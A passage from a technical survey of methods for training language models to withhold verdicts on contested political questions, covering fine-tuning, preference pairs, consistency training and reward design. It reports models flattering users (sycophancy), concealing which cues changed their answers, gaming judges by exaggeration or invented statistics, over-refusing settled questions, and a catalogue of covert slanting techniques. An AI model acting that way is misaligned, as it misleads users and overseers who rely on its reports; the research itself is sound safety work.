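Hoffmann and colleagues had four writers from different backgrounds produce 300 questions and answers on 89 topics without a scientific consensus. The writers reviewed one another's answers and dropped those that still failed after two rounds of revision. Writing three first drafts of neutral answers took an hour or two, including research. All four writers reported distress and a lack of motivation at some point, perhaps because they had to argue positions they disagreed with. They enjoyed writing blatantly one-sided answers, which were also useful as examples of what to avoid.

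Annotators then scored each answer for neutrality from 0 to 5. One answer about lowering the drinking age mentioned a strong movement for change and pointed out that most countries set the age at 18. It gave no verdict but scored only 2 because it left out the case for keeping the age at 21. Another answer scored 4 for presenting both sides in reply to "We should never lower the drinking age, don't you think?" A target answer needs to withhold a verdict and include the arguments that the user didn't ask for.

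#### Why contrast cases matter

Without contrast cases, a model can learn to stay neutral even when it should object. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on pairs of personal-advice answers. They always favoured the neutral answer, even in response to statements of harmful intent. The share of answers to such statements that took an explicit stance fell from 15.7% to 0.6%.

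The trained model's answers weren't neutral in effect, either. When a user admitted cheating on a girlfriend, it said the user's feelings were valid and didn't discuss the cheating. A political answer could fail similarly by praising the user's values and then declining to give a verdict. Reviewers should check target answers for this kind of sympathy, especially when the user has revealed a political view.

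### Holding out topics and framings

Testing the model on material held out of training shows whether it has learned the policy or just memorised examples. For example, a developer with 100 topics, each presented in ten kinds of framing, could hold out 20 topics and two kinds of framing.

| | Eight trained framings | Two new framings |
|---|---|---|
| 80 trained topics | 640 prompts for training | 160 prompts that test whether abstention carries over to new framings |
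| 20 new topics | 160 prompts that test whether the model can recognise other contested questions | 40 prompts that test both at once |

A model that has memorised a list of sensitive topics will do well on new framings of abortion but badly on a topic missing from the list, such as rent control. A model that has learned to react to certain phrases will do well on a rent control question that uses those phrases but badly on new framings of abortion.

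Whole categories have to be held out from training. If the model trains on "Answer yes or no" and the test uses "One word only", the test measures sensitivity to paraphrase, not to a new kind of framing. Holding out forced choices means removing all of them from training, including multiple-choice questions. Related topics should also stay on the same side of the split, because a model that trains on abortion has already seen many of the arguments about parental consent for a minor's abortion. The held-out material needs contrast cases, as the audit does.

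### Fine-tuning on the answers

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the target answer y to each prompt x. It minimises

−log p(y | x) = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the answer's t-th token, which is a word or part of one. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.2 adds 1.6 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1.

Hoffmann and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on their 132 best answers. They tried both updating all the model's weights and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small number of added weights. In a further version, they followed LoRA with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained on all 300 scored answers, good and bad. They tested the models with questions about the 89 trained topics and 30 new ones. The table shows the share of neutral answers when instructions came before each question.

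| Training | Trained topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 80% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 95% | 92% |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 97% | 98% |
| LoRA, then reinforcement learning | 99% | 99% |

This is the closest published test of the approach, and its success with so few examples is encouraging. Without the instructions, the LoRA version kept most of the improvement and was neutral on 92% of trained topics and 90% of new ones. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the quality of the answers, reducing the share that oversimplified the issue from about 31% to 9%.

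Updating all the weights produced answers with supporting details, such as facts or examples, 80% of the time on trained topics but only 54% of the time on new ones. LoRA showed no such drop.

The test used ten question templates, some of which took a side or asked for the model's opinion. The table averages over all ten, which could hide a template on which the model often takes a side. The test also did not compare new kinds of framing with familiar ones.

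### Adding preference pairs

A preference pair shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Suppose a user writes, "I own guns, and I think banning semi-automatic rifles is absurd. Yes or no: should they be banned?"

- **Preferred:** "I'll leave that decision to you. Supporters of a ban say these rifles let one person shoot many people quickly. Opponents say that most owners use them lawfully and that most gun murders involve handguns."
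- **Rejected:** "No. Most owners use these rifles lawfully, and most gun murders involve handguns. A ban would punish responsible people and do little to reduce crime."

The answers have a similar length and tone, so the model can't learn to prefer longer or friendlier ones. The developer should add a matching pair in which the user supports a ban and the rejected answer says "Yes". The developer should also add pairs in which the rejected answer abstains. For example, if the same gun owner asks whether most US gun murders involve handguns, the preferred answer is "Yes" and the rejected one says that people disagree.

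Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the training. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β[log p(y⁺ | x)/p₀(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)/p₀(y⁻ | x)]),

where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability, β controls the strength of the comparison, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training raises the log probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.31.

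Both answers in a preference pair should come from the same model or the same group of writers. Blank and colleagues found that preference data can pass on sycophancy from the models that generated it, even when the subject is neutral.

### How far abstention spreads

Training a model to abstain on abortion should affect related contested questions but not questions about abortion law or medicine. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, built a benchmark called SELECT that measures a similar kind of spread. They made models refuse to discuss a harmless subject, such as rivers, and then measured:

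- the abstention rate, which is the share of questions about the subject that the model refuses;
- generalisation, which is the share it refuses about narrower subjects, such as the Nile;
- specificity, which is the share it answers about broader or neighbouring subjects, such as bodies of water in general or oceans.

The fine-tuning data included 40 questions about each subject and the narrower subjects within it, with eight refusals to each question. It also included five ordinary answers about other subjects for every refusal, the ratio that worked best in tests. The table averages the results for the four open models tested with every method. Activation steering changes a model's internal state as it runs, pushing it towards refusal when a question resembles the forbidden subject.

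| Method | Abstention rate | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 78% | 54% | 79% |
| Activation steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 63% | 46% | 85% |

Fine-tuning generalized best to narrower subjects, but it made the models refuse nearly a third of the questions they should have answered. Adding DPO made them more precise but less likely to refuse when they should.

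The benchmark also has combined subjects, such as drinking alcohol in parks, where the model should refuse the combination but still discuss other uses of parks. After fine-tuning, specificity on these subjects fell to 48%. This is the more worrying result for contested questions, because they are combinations too. For example, the model has to withhold a verdict on whether abortion should be legal while still answering other questions about abortion.

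SELECT measures outright refusal of harmless subjects, so its results don't predict how well a model would abstain on politics. Refusing to mention rivers may also be easier to learn than explaining a debate without taking a side. But the results suggest that most contrast cases should be close to the contested question, because ordinary answers about cooking won't teach a model which questions about abortion it should still answer.

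### Rewarding written traits

Anthropic also uses character training, which doesn't need a target answer for every prompt. Anthropic writes down traits that Claude should have and uses reinforcement learning to reward responses that are closer to them. Under one trait, Claude should "provide information or discuss different perspectives without expressing personal opinions or taking sides" on subjects including abortion rights and gun control. Anthropic has trained models on traits like this since early 2024.

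A trait can apply to wordings nobody thought to write down, and it is easier to change than thousands of answers. But the model still learns from its responses to particular prompts, so the developer needs prompts with a wide range of framings. If the prompts are all polite, neutral questions, the reward will rarely penalise the failures that appear when users demand a verdict.

Traits can also conflict with the rest of a developer's rule. Under another trait on Anthropic's list, Claude avoids producing rhetoric that could be used in political advertising or could unduly change people's political views. A strict reading would rule out many persuasive speeches, but Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Character training should therefore include advocacy requests as contrast cases. Anthropic calls the process experimental and doesn't report how much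 the traits alone changed Claude's answers.

### Consistency training

If a model already abstains when a question is worded neutrally, those answers can be used to train it on other wordings. Consistency training uses this idea to teach a model to behave the same way when a prompt changes in an irrelevant way. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two versions of it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025).

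#### Matching the output

The output version, bias-augmented consistency training, has three steps:

1. Give the model a clean prompt x, such as "Should abortion be legal?", and save its answer y.
2. Write a changed prompt x′, such as "I'm a lifelong conservative. Should abortion be legal?"
3. Fine-tune the model to minimise −log p(y | x′), so that it gives the saved answer to the changed prompt.

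This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the model writes its own target answers. When the developer revises the rule for contested questions, the model can generate new answers without anyone rewriting them by hand, provided it already follows the new rule on clean prompts. Using the model's current answers also avoids training a strong model to imitate a weaker one. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 90% to 66%.

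However, copying the clean answer word for word isn't always right. A loaded question deserves a comment on its wording, which the clean answer won't contain, and a user who asks for one word shouldn't get four paragraphs. For these framings, the developer can edit the saved answer before training on it. The developer can use the answer unedited when the change to the prompt should make no difference, such as when the user states their politics.

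#### Matching the activations

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation consistency training makes these numbers similar for the clean and changed prompts. It minimises the average of

‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

over layers and tokens, where h₀(x) holds the original model's activations on the clean prompt and h(x′) holds those of the model in training on the changed one. No answer is involved.

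Irpan and colleagues first tested the idea without training, by overwriting activations in a small model, Gemma 2 2B. When a prompt included a user's wrong suggestion, the model avoided the wrong answer 49% of the time. This rose to 86% when they replaced its activations with those from the same prompt without the suggestion.

Comparing activations token by token requires text that the two prompts share. Training on all the tokens was unstable, so the researchers matched only the identical text at the end. That works if a user describes their politics and then asks the standard question, because the whole question is identical. But "Should abortion be legal?" and "Should politicians be allowed to force women to stay pregnant?" have only the question mark in common at the end. The output version is therefore more widely useful for training abstention across many wordings.

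#### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained five models on factual multiple-choice questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer on a separate set of questions. For DPO, the preferred answer was the model's reply to the prompt without the user's opinion, and the rejected answer was its reply to the prompt with that opinion included.

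| Model | Before training | Output consistency | Activation consistency | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Both kinds of consistency training improved the four Gemma models by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, had less room to improve, and its gain from activation training was within the margin of error. DPO worked best on the smallest model but made Gemini worse.

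These questions had correct answers, and the aim was to stop users from talking the model out of them. The experiment did not measure abstention. The method should work fairly well when users state their politics, which is also an irrelevant cue, but less well when a question is worded in a loaded way.

### When the clean answer takes a side

Consistency training teaches the model to respond to other wordings of a question as it does to the clean prompt. If the model answers "Should abortion be legal?" with "Yes, within limits", it will learn to give the same answer to conservatives, to liberals and under every other framing. The abstention gap would then be zero even though the model never abstains.

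The problem is less obvious when the model abstains only some of the time. Suppose it abstains 60% of the time on the clean prompt and 20% of the time when the user demands "yes" or "no". If the developer trains it on a random sample of its answers to the clean prompt and the method works perfectly, it will abstain 60% of the time under both framings. The gap disappears, but the lowest rate, now 60%, is still far too low.

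Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found this kind of effect with sycophancy. They first fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems in which the user was always right and the model agreed, which led the models to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training then increased the sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points with the activation version and 10.0 with the output version, though the output version's effect varied a lot between runs. Africa and Mani explain that their models' clean answers were often already sycophantic, unlike those in the DeepMind study. They advise developers to correct sycophancy before consistency training.

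For contested questions, the developer first needs to make sure the answer to each clean prompt is an abstention. The developer can sample several answers to each clean prompt and keep only those classified as abstentions by a judge that has been checked against human labels. If a topic produces no abstentions, the developer can generate answers again with a system prompt instructing the model to abstain, or write an abstention by hand.

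The neutral question from a stranger may also be the wrong source of target answers. In Timoneda's experiment, Claude took a side on Catalan independence more often with strangers than with users who had already discussed it. The developer should test the model on several framings and take the target answers from one where it abstains reliably.

#### Matching rates instead of answers

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the model to show one chosen behaviour equally often under each wording, leaving the rest of the answer free to vary. If that behaviour is abstention, the method directly aims to equalise abstention rates across wordings.

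Let p(f) be the abstention rate under framing f and p* the target rate, taken from a framing where the model does well. Let T be 1 if an answer abstains and 0 if it doesn't. Each answer gets the reward

r = −(p(f) − p*)(T − p(f)).

Suppose the target abstention rate is 97% and the model abstains only 20% of the time when the user demands a one-word answer. An abstaining answer receives a reward of 0.77 × 0.80 = 0.62, and a verdict receives 0.77 × (−0.20) = −0.15. Both rewards shrink towards zero as the abstention rate approaches the target. A short reply can receive as much reward as a long one, and the model can comment on loaded wording without penalty. But the reward also does not measure the quality of the arguments, so the developer would have to score that separately.

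Imran and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy with two models, again using factual questions. They trained on one kind of misleading cue and tested on five others. With Llama 3.1 8B, output consistency training and rate matching reduced the influence of the new cues about equally. With GPT OSS 20B, rate matching reduced the new cues' average influence, but output consistency training did not, and it made the model more vulnerable to the only cue that spanned several turns. These results are a good reason to hold out whole kinds of framing for testing, including repeated requests for a verdict.

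Output training also made both models less likely to mention a cue that had changed their answer. If the same happened with political cues, a developer reading the model's reasoning could miss the influence of the user's politics. Rate matching largely avoided this problem, but it needs much more computing power per question because the model has to answer every version many times. Imran and colleagues used 128 answers per version.

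### Methods aimed at framing

Two methods from 2026 try to reduce framing effects while the model is running, without retraining it.

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has the model answer a question, rewrite the question with the opposite framing, write a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revise its answer. Given "Should doctors be allowed to kill unborn children?", the model might rewrite the question to be about forcing women to stay pregnant, then detect that its first answer wouldn't suit both versions.

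The DeFrame study tested eight models on social stereotypes, including questions where the story doesn't say which person did something and the right answer is "Unknown". DeFrame reduced average bias by 93% and the difference in bias between positive and negative framings by 92%. Other debiasing prompts often lowered average bias but left much of the difference between framings.

Choosing "Unknown" resembles abstaining, since the model has to avoid a tempting answer. But the reason to choose it is missing evidence rather than a dispute about values, so the results may not carry over to contested questions. DeFrame also needs four calls to the model for each question. A developer could run it once on the training prompts and fine-tune the model on the revised answers, which would avoid the extra calls when people use the model.

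Hwang and colleagues' method, VALIGN, changes the model's activations. They ask the model which values guide its decisions and turn its internal state at that point into a direction w. They also compare its activations on differently framed versions of the same case to find the four directions, v₁ to v₄, along which framing changes them most. When the model reads a new case, the method adds w to its activation h and removes the framing directions:

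h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ(h* · vᵢ)vᵢ

Here α sets the strength of the push towards the model's values. A system prompt also instructs the model to rely on its core values rather than on how the case is presented. The share of choices that changed with framing fell from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral 7B, and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen2.5 7B.

VALIGN makes a model's verdicts steadier, which helps when a task requires a choice. On a contested question, it could make the model take the same side more firmly, because it steers the answer towards the model's own values. A developer who wants abstention might keep the step that removes the framing directions and replace w with a direction that separates abstentions from verdicts. Hwang and colleagues didn't test this change, and their models always had to choose.

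## Training with rewards on opposed pairs of prompts

A model can withhold its verdict and still favour one side through its choice of words and evidence. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this slant with Political Consistency Training (PCT), which uses reinforcement learning to make a model treat matching left-wing and right-wing subjects alike. Other models judge its answers, whereas in ordinary consistency training a model learns from its own answers. A developer who wants abstention could reuse much of the design, although PCT does not train abstention and its reward discourages it.

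### Slant that appears only in comparison

Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and Islam. The answer about Christianity blamed the religion and its institutions for ten kinds of harm, including colonialism and the cover-up of sexual abuse. The answer about Islam began by declining to attack any religion, then criticised particular laws, governments and extremist movements. Someone who saw only one of the answers might find it reasonable.

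They call this "covert political bias" and list 38 techniques that produce it, in seven categories.

| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Giving a policy's costs but not its benefits |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Burying an awkward fact in the middle of a paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | Calling one government a "regime" |
| Agency and causality | 7 | Writing "mistakes were made" to protect an ally |
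| Sourcing and authority | 5 | Setting a "respected analyst" against a "partisan blogger" |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Meeting a criticism by pointing to the critic's own faults |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Demanding strong evidence from one side only |

The list is also useful for checking abstentions. An answer that sets out both sides of the abortion debate can still use several of these techniques, such as stating one side's facts flatly and hedging the other's.

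### Two scores and their shortcuts

The benchmark, Polarized Contrastive Pairs, has 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Each pair appears with four descriptions (good, bad, right and wrong) and five templates, such as "Argue that Barack Obama is good", which makes 1,000 pairs of prompts.

For Sentiment Consistency, an LLM judge compares the rhetoric of the two answers in a pair and gives 0 for no bias, 1 for slight bias or 2 for frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, a judge reads each answer separately and rates how well it does what the user asked. Phan and colleagues convert both averages to percentages, where higher is better.

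A model can do well on either score without responding as intended. If it describes both Obama and Reagan as complex figures with supporters and critics, it does well on Sentiment Consistency because it treats them equally, but it hasn't argued for either as requested. A model that adopts the slant of every prompt does well on Helpfulness Consistency, even if it exaggerates wildly.

Some older models resemble these extremes. Claude 3 Opus scored 48.6% for Sentiment Consistency but only 24.4% for Helpfulness Consistency, while OpenAI's o3 scored 34.7% and 87.2%.

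The two scores don't fully block the second shortcut. Phan and colleagues expect a model that adopts every slant to score badly on Sentiment Consistency, but the judge's instructions give a perfect score for symmetric treatment, so a model that exaggerates equally for both sides could pass.

Helpfulness Consistency also doesn't measure consistency, because it averages the help given to the two sides. A model that helps one side fully and refuses the other gets 50%, the same as a model that helps both sides halfway. A developer should report a separate score for each side.

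### Training prompts and anchors

The training topics come from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model filtered the list to about 500 topics that were politically or socially controversial and divided left from right in US or Western politics. Phan and colleagues turned these into two sets of 500 prompts.

The first set trains helpfulness. Its prompts ask how good or how bad a left-wing or right-wing position is, for example "Tell me how bad strict abortion bans are for women's health".

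The second set uses open prompts, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi", to train balance. For each prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two "anchor" answers in advance. It was told to write the left anchor as a secret left-wing activist who appears neutral, makes no incorrect claims and subtly persuades the user, and it had matching instructions for the right anchor. During training, the judge rates each new answer on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor), with 3 as the balanced midpoint.

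The training judge scores each of the model's answers alone, even though the method aims to make answers consistent across opposing prompts. Only the benchmark's Sentiment Consistency judge compares the two answers in a pair.

### Why the reward multiplies balance and helpfulness

For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

r(y | x) = r_help(h) for the helpfulness prompts,

r(y | x) = r_bias(b) × r_aux(a) for the balance prompts.

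Here h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 5, b is the position between the anchors, and a is a second helpfulness score from 0 to 2. On the helpfulness prompts, gibberish earns −4, a refusal −2, and the best answers 2. To get the top mark, an answer must commit to the requested position, support it with specific evidence, and show awareness of strong counterarguments.

On the balance prompts, r_bias is 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for a somewhat slanted one and 1 for a strongly slanted one. The factor r_aux is 0 for an answer with no real substance, 1 for one that covers both sides but reaches only an empty conclusion, and 3 for one that reaches a genuine conclusion. The table shows the products of r_bias and r_aux.

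| | No substance | Both sides, empty conclusion | Evidence and a genuine conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If the reward added the factors instead of multiplying them, a balanced answer with no substance would earn 4 + 0 = 4, the same as a detailed but strongly slanted one (1 + 3 = 4). Multiplication reduces the empty answer's reward to zero.

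The idea comes from Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), who trained OpenAI models with a reward of helpfulness times safety in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Both scores can fall to zero, so a dangerous answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. In PCT, only a lack of substance reduces the reward to zero, and a strongly slanted answer can still get 3.

### Results

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with low-rank adaptation. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers during training, and GPT-5.5 judged the final benchmark. Using different judges makes it less likely that the model improved only by learning the training judge's quirks. The last column of the table gives results on Anthropic's test of even-handedness.

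| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B with PCT | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

These are large improvements for about 1,000 training prompts. The even-handedness result is the most convincing because Anthropic's prompts differ substantially from the training prompts. The other two scores come from a benchmark that shares its list of techniques, one of its templates, and probably some of its subjects with the training.

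A score of 61.5% means there is still a lot of slant. If the percentage is a simple rescaling of the judge's marks, the average pair received 0.77 out of 2 for bias. Between 38.5% and 77% of pairs would then have shown some asymmetry, depending on how many of them were only slightly biased.

The improvement doesn't depend on using GPT-5.5 as the judge. With three other judges, the trained model's Sentiment Consistency was between 45.2% and 59.8%, and its average of the two scores was always the highest. The order of the other models changed with the judge. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each came first among them when acting as the judge, though by small margins.

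PCT also made the model less sensitive to the template. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 47.4% for Sentiment Consistency, but its scores on individual templates ranged from 18.0% for "Tell me how good X is" to 71.0% for "Argue that X is good" (and the equivalent prompts with "bad", "right" and "wrong"). The PCT model's scores ranged from 52.2% to 67.2%.

The training changed more than the style of the model's answers. Phan and colleagues used forced choices to infer how the model values the lives of different groups. On average, its valuations of other racial groups differed from its valuation of white people by a factor of about 38 before training and about 3 after. On an axis of US policy preferences, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0. This made it more centrist, but the test could not show whether it was more likely to abstain, because the only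 allowed answers were "A" and "B".

Training can also make a model much less even-handed. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers with deliberate political slants, and its score on Anthropic's test fell from 82.0% to 49.8%. In another version, they labelled each training prompt with the slant of its answer, then asked the trained model for unbiased answers. It scored 64.8%, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. Removing slanted examples would be better than relying on labels.

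### Prompting as an alternative

Phan and colleagues tested whether instructions could replace training by giving Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public system prompt on even-handedness. Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average barely changed.

Part of that fall reflects a disagreement about what counts as helpful. In its prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to end persuasive writing with opposing perspectives. The benchmark's judge accepts a brief caveat but marks an answer down for discussing the other side at length. A user who wants a speech to deliver might agree with the judge, while a student preparing for a debate might prefer Anthropic's version.

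Anthropic has since changed its instructions. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (9 November 2026) covers questions about politicians and parties. If the user asks for information, Claude should describe the person's record without volunteering arguments for or against them. If the user asks for a critique or defence, Claude should provide it in full, then give the strongest opposing arguments in a few sentences. In both cases, it should not add its own verdict on contested matters. The results for Opus 4.7 may not apply to Opus 5.

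### Problems with the method

In PCT, "balanced" means halfway between two answers that Gemini wrote. If the left-wing answer is mild and the right-wing answer is extreme, the midpoint is to the right of centre, and the trained model learns to lean right.

Phan and colleagues used an LLM judge to check the anchors and found that 97.6% of Gemini's pairs differed enough to be usable, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's, where the two anchors in a pair were often nearly indistinguishable. This audit tests whether the anchors differ and lean in the requested directions, but not whether they are equally far from the centre. Asking people on both sides to rate the anchors would be a better check.

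The midpoint can also be the wrong target when a topic includes settled facts. The topic filter selects topics with strong left-right disagreement, which is close to defining a contested question by public opinion. If an answer about climate policy states plainly that humans are the main cause of warming, and the judge places it slightly towards the left anchor, its reward could fall from 12 to 6. Phan and colleagues argue that the method leaves consensus positions alone, but the reward has no separate term for accuracy. The helpfulness judge also gives credit for specific statistics but isn't instructed to verify them, so a model could raise its reward by inventing some.

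Some of the benchmark's pairs are not morally or factually alike. The benchmark pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism, and because every pair appears with every description, models have to argue that each is good. Treating these two requests differently isn't necessarily political bias. Veganism and the carnivore diet are another pair, and a model that finds better evidence for one diet should be able to say so. This problem mostly affects the benchmark, since training doesn't compare answers across a pair. Reviewers with different politics could remove pairs they agree are unequal.

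The topics are also mainly American. The filter excludes regional conflicts that don't match the US divide between left and right, so it would probably exclude Catalan independence. Every conversation has a single turn, so the training does not cover users who reveal their politics first or keep pressing for a verdict. Timoneda found many of the failures to abstain in those situations.

### A reward that favours verdicts

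The training judge's instructions list "verdict avoidance" as a way of faking neutrality. If the model answers "Tell me about abortion" with detailed arguments on both sides and leaves the decision to the user, the answer can score at most 4. The same answer can score 12 if it ends with a qualified verdict instead, and even a somewhat slanted verdict can score 6.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If four answers earn 12, 6, 4 and 0, the average is 5.5. In this example, the slanted verdict scores above the average and becomes more common with training, while the balanced answer without a verdict scores below it and becomes less common.

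Phan and colleagues have a good reason to penalise some of these answers, such as "Abortion remains a significant debate", which gives the user no information. But their rubric treats a lack of substance and a lack of a verdict as the same fault. Hoffmann and colleagues' annotators distinguished the two. They gave failing scores to neutral but uninformative answers and high scores to answers that explained the main views well without choosing between them. A reward can therefore penalise empty answers without favouring verdicts.

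The PCT benchmark has no open questions such as "Should abortion be legal?", so its results don't show how often the trained model would abstain. Given the reward, a developer should not expect PCT to increase abstention, and should check whether abstention falls after training.

### Routing rewards by type of request

The design in this subsection is inferred from the work above and has not been tested. PCT already labels each training prompt, and the label determines which judge scores the answer. A developer could use such labels to reward the model for abstaining on opinion questions and for helping with advocacy requests.

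| Type of request | Example | Earns a high reward | Earns little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion question | "Should abortion be legal?" | Good arguments on both sides, no verdict | A verdict, a refusal or vague remarks |
| Advocacy request | "Write a speech for legal abortion." | A strong, accurate speech | A refusal or a speech full of disclaimers |
| Settled question | "Does abortion cause breast cancer?" | The correct answer | Saying that people disagree |

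For opinion questions, the reward could be

r = A × Q × B,

where A is 1 if the answer abstains and 0 if it gives a verdict, Q rates the quality of the arguments from 0 to 3, and B is PCT's balance score of 4, 2 or 1. A balanced abstention with good arguments earns 1 × 3 × 4 = 12. The same arguments followed by a verdict earn 0, and so does a bare refusal, because Q is 0.

For advocacy requests, the reward should compare the two sides directly, which PCT's training does not do. If h is the score of one speech and h′ the score of the opposing speech, each speech could earn the average of its own score and the lower of the two:

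r = ½h + ½min(h, h′).

If the two speeches score 5 and 2, their rewards are 3.5 and 2. Improving the weaker speech to a score of 3 raises the rewards to 4 and 3. Weakening the stronger speech to a score of 4 instead lowers its reward to 3. The model therefore can't gain by making both speeches equally bad.

Prompts need careful labeling because some fit two types. "Tell me how good gun control is" could be a request for one side's case or a leading question about the model's opinion. Anthropic's system prompt has the sensible default of treating a request to argue for a position as a request for the best case its defenders would make. The model never sees the labels, so the training set should include many borderline prompts to help it learn the distinction.

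GRPO also provides no training signal when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. If the model gives a verdict every time a user demands "yes" or "no", every answer earns 0. The developer should therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning, so that the model abstains in at least some of the sampled answers.

The opposite risk is that abstention spreads to settled questions. Research on factual questions shows that abstention depends heavily on the reward. In *TruthRL* (2025), a two-level reward nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, while a three-level reward, which ranked abstention between right and wrong answers, kept some of them. But *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention collapse" under fixed three-level rewards, after which the sampled answers no longer differ and learning stops. On settled questions, the routed reward could give some credit for admitting ignorance, but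 it should give none for calling the question a matter of opinion.

The reward described so far scores each wording separately. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) groups equivalent wordings and rewards the model for giving similarly informative answers to all of them. An abstention and a verdict can be equally informative, so this reward alone can't tell them apart, but a developer could use the same grouping and give extra weight to the wording with the lowest abstention rate.

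The choice of judge could matter as much as the formula. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges and found that changing only the judge substantially changed the quality of the result. It also used two judges and ignored answers on which they strongly disagreed. A developer training a model to abstain should send some of those disputed answers to human reviewers, because the answers probably include the borderline verdicts the model most needs to learn about.

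A developer could test whether routing is worth the extra effort by training one copy of a model with it and another with supervised fine-tuning alone, using the same topics, and then running the same audit on both. Fine-tuning alone already worked well on new topics for Hoffmann and colleagues, so the routed version would have to do better on the difficult framings to be worthwhile.

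## Checking for side effects and leftover leanings

Training a model to abstain on contested questions can make it abstain on questions it should answer. It can also leave in place a political leaning that no longer appears in answers to direct questions but still affects how the model chooses, judges and writes. A developer should test for both problems before and after training, because the original model may already have one or both.

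### Over-abstention

As with the contrast cases in training, the most useful test questions are close to contested ones.

#### Settled facts

The test should include some facts unwelcome to each political camp. For example, a model should say plainly that humans are the main cause of recent warming, and that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal. Some questions should come from users who reject the answer, since Gemma abstained on climate change mainly when the user was a sceptic.

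The language of the question can also affect the answer. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, ChatGPT answered that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy.

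A model that sometimes over-abstains can still answer every question in a test. If a model answers all n independent questions, the 95% upper limit on its over-abstention rate is about 3/n, so after 100 questions the true rate could still be 3%. To be confident that the rate is below 2%, a developer needs about 150 questions without a failure, and another 150 for each framing it wants to check.

#### Writing for either side

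For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and elsewhere tested political writing by six language models. They took 107 policy issues, mostly from online quizzes that match voters with parties, and combined them with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and social media posts. Each prompt had three versions: one only stated the proposal, one called it a good idea and one called it a bad idea. The models wrote about 148,000 texts in Swedish in July and August 2026.

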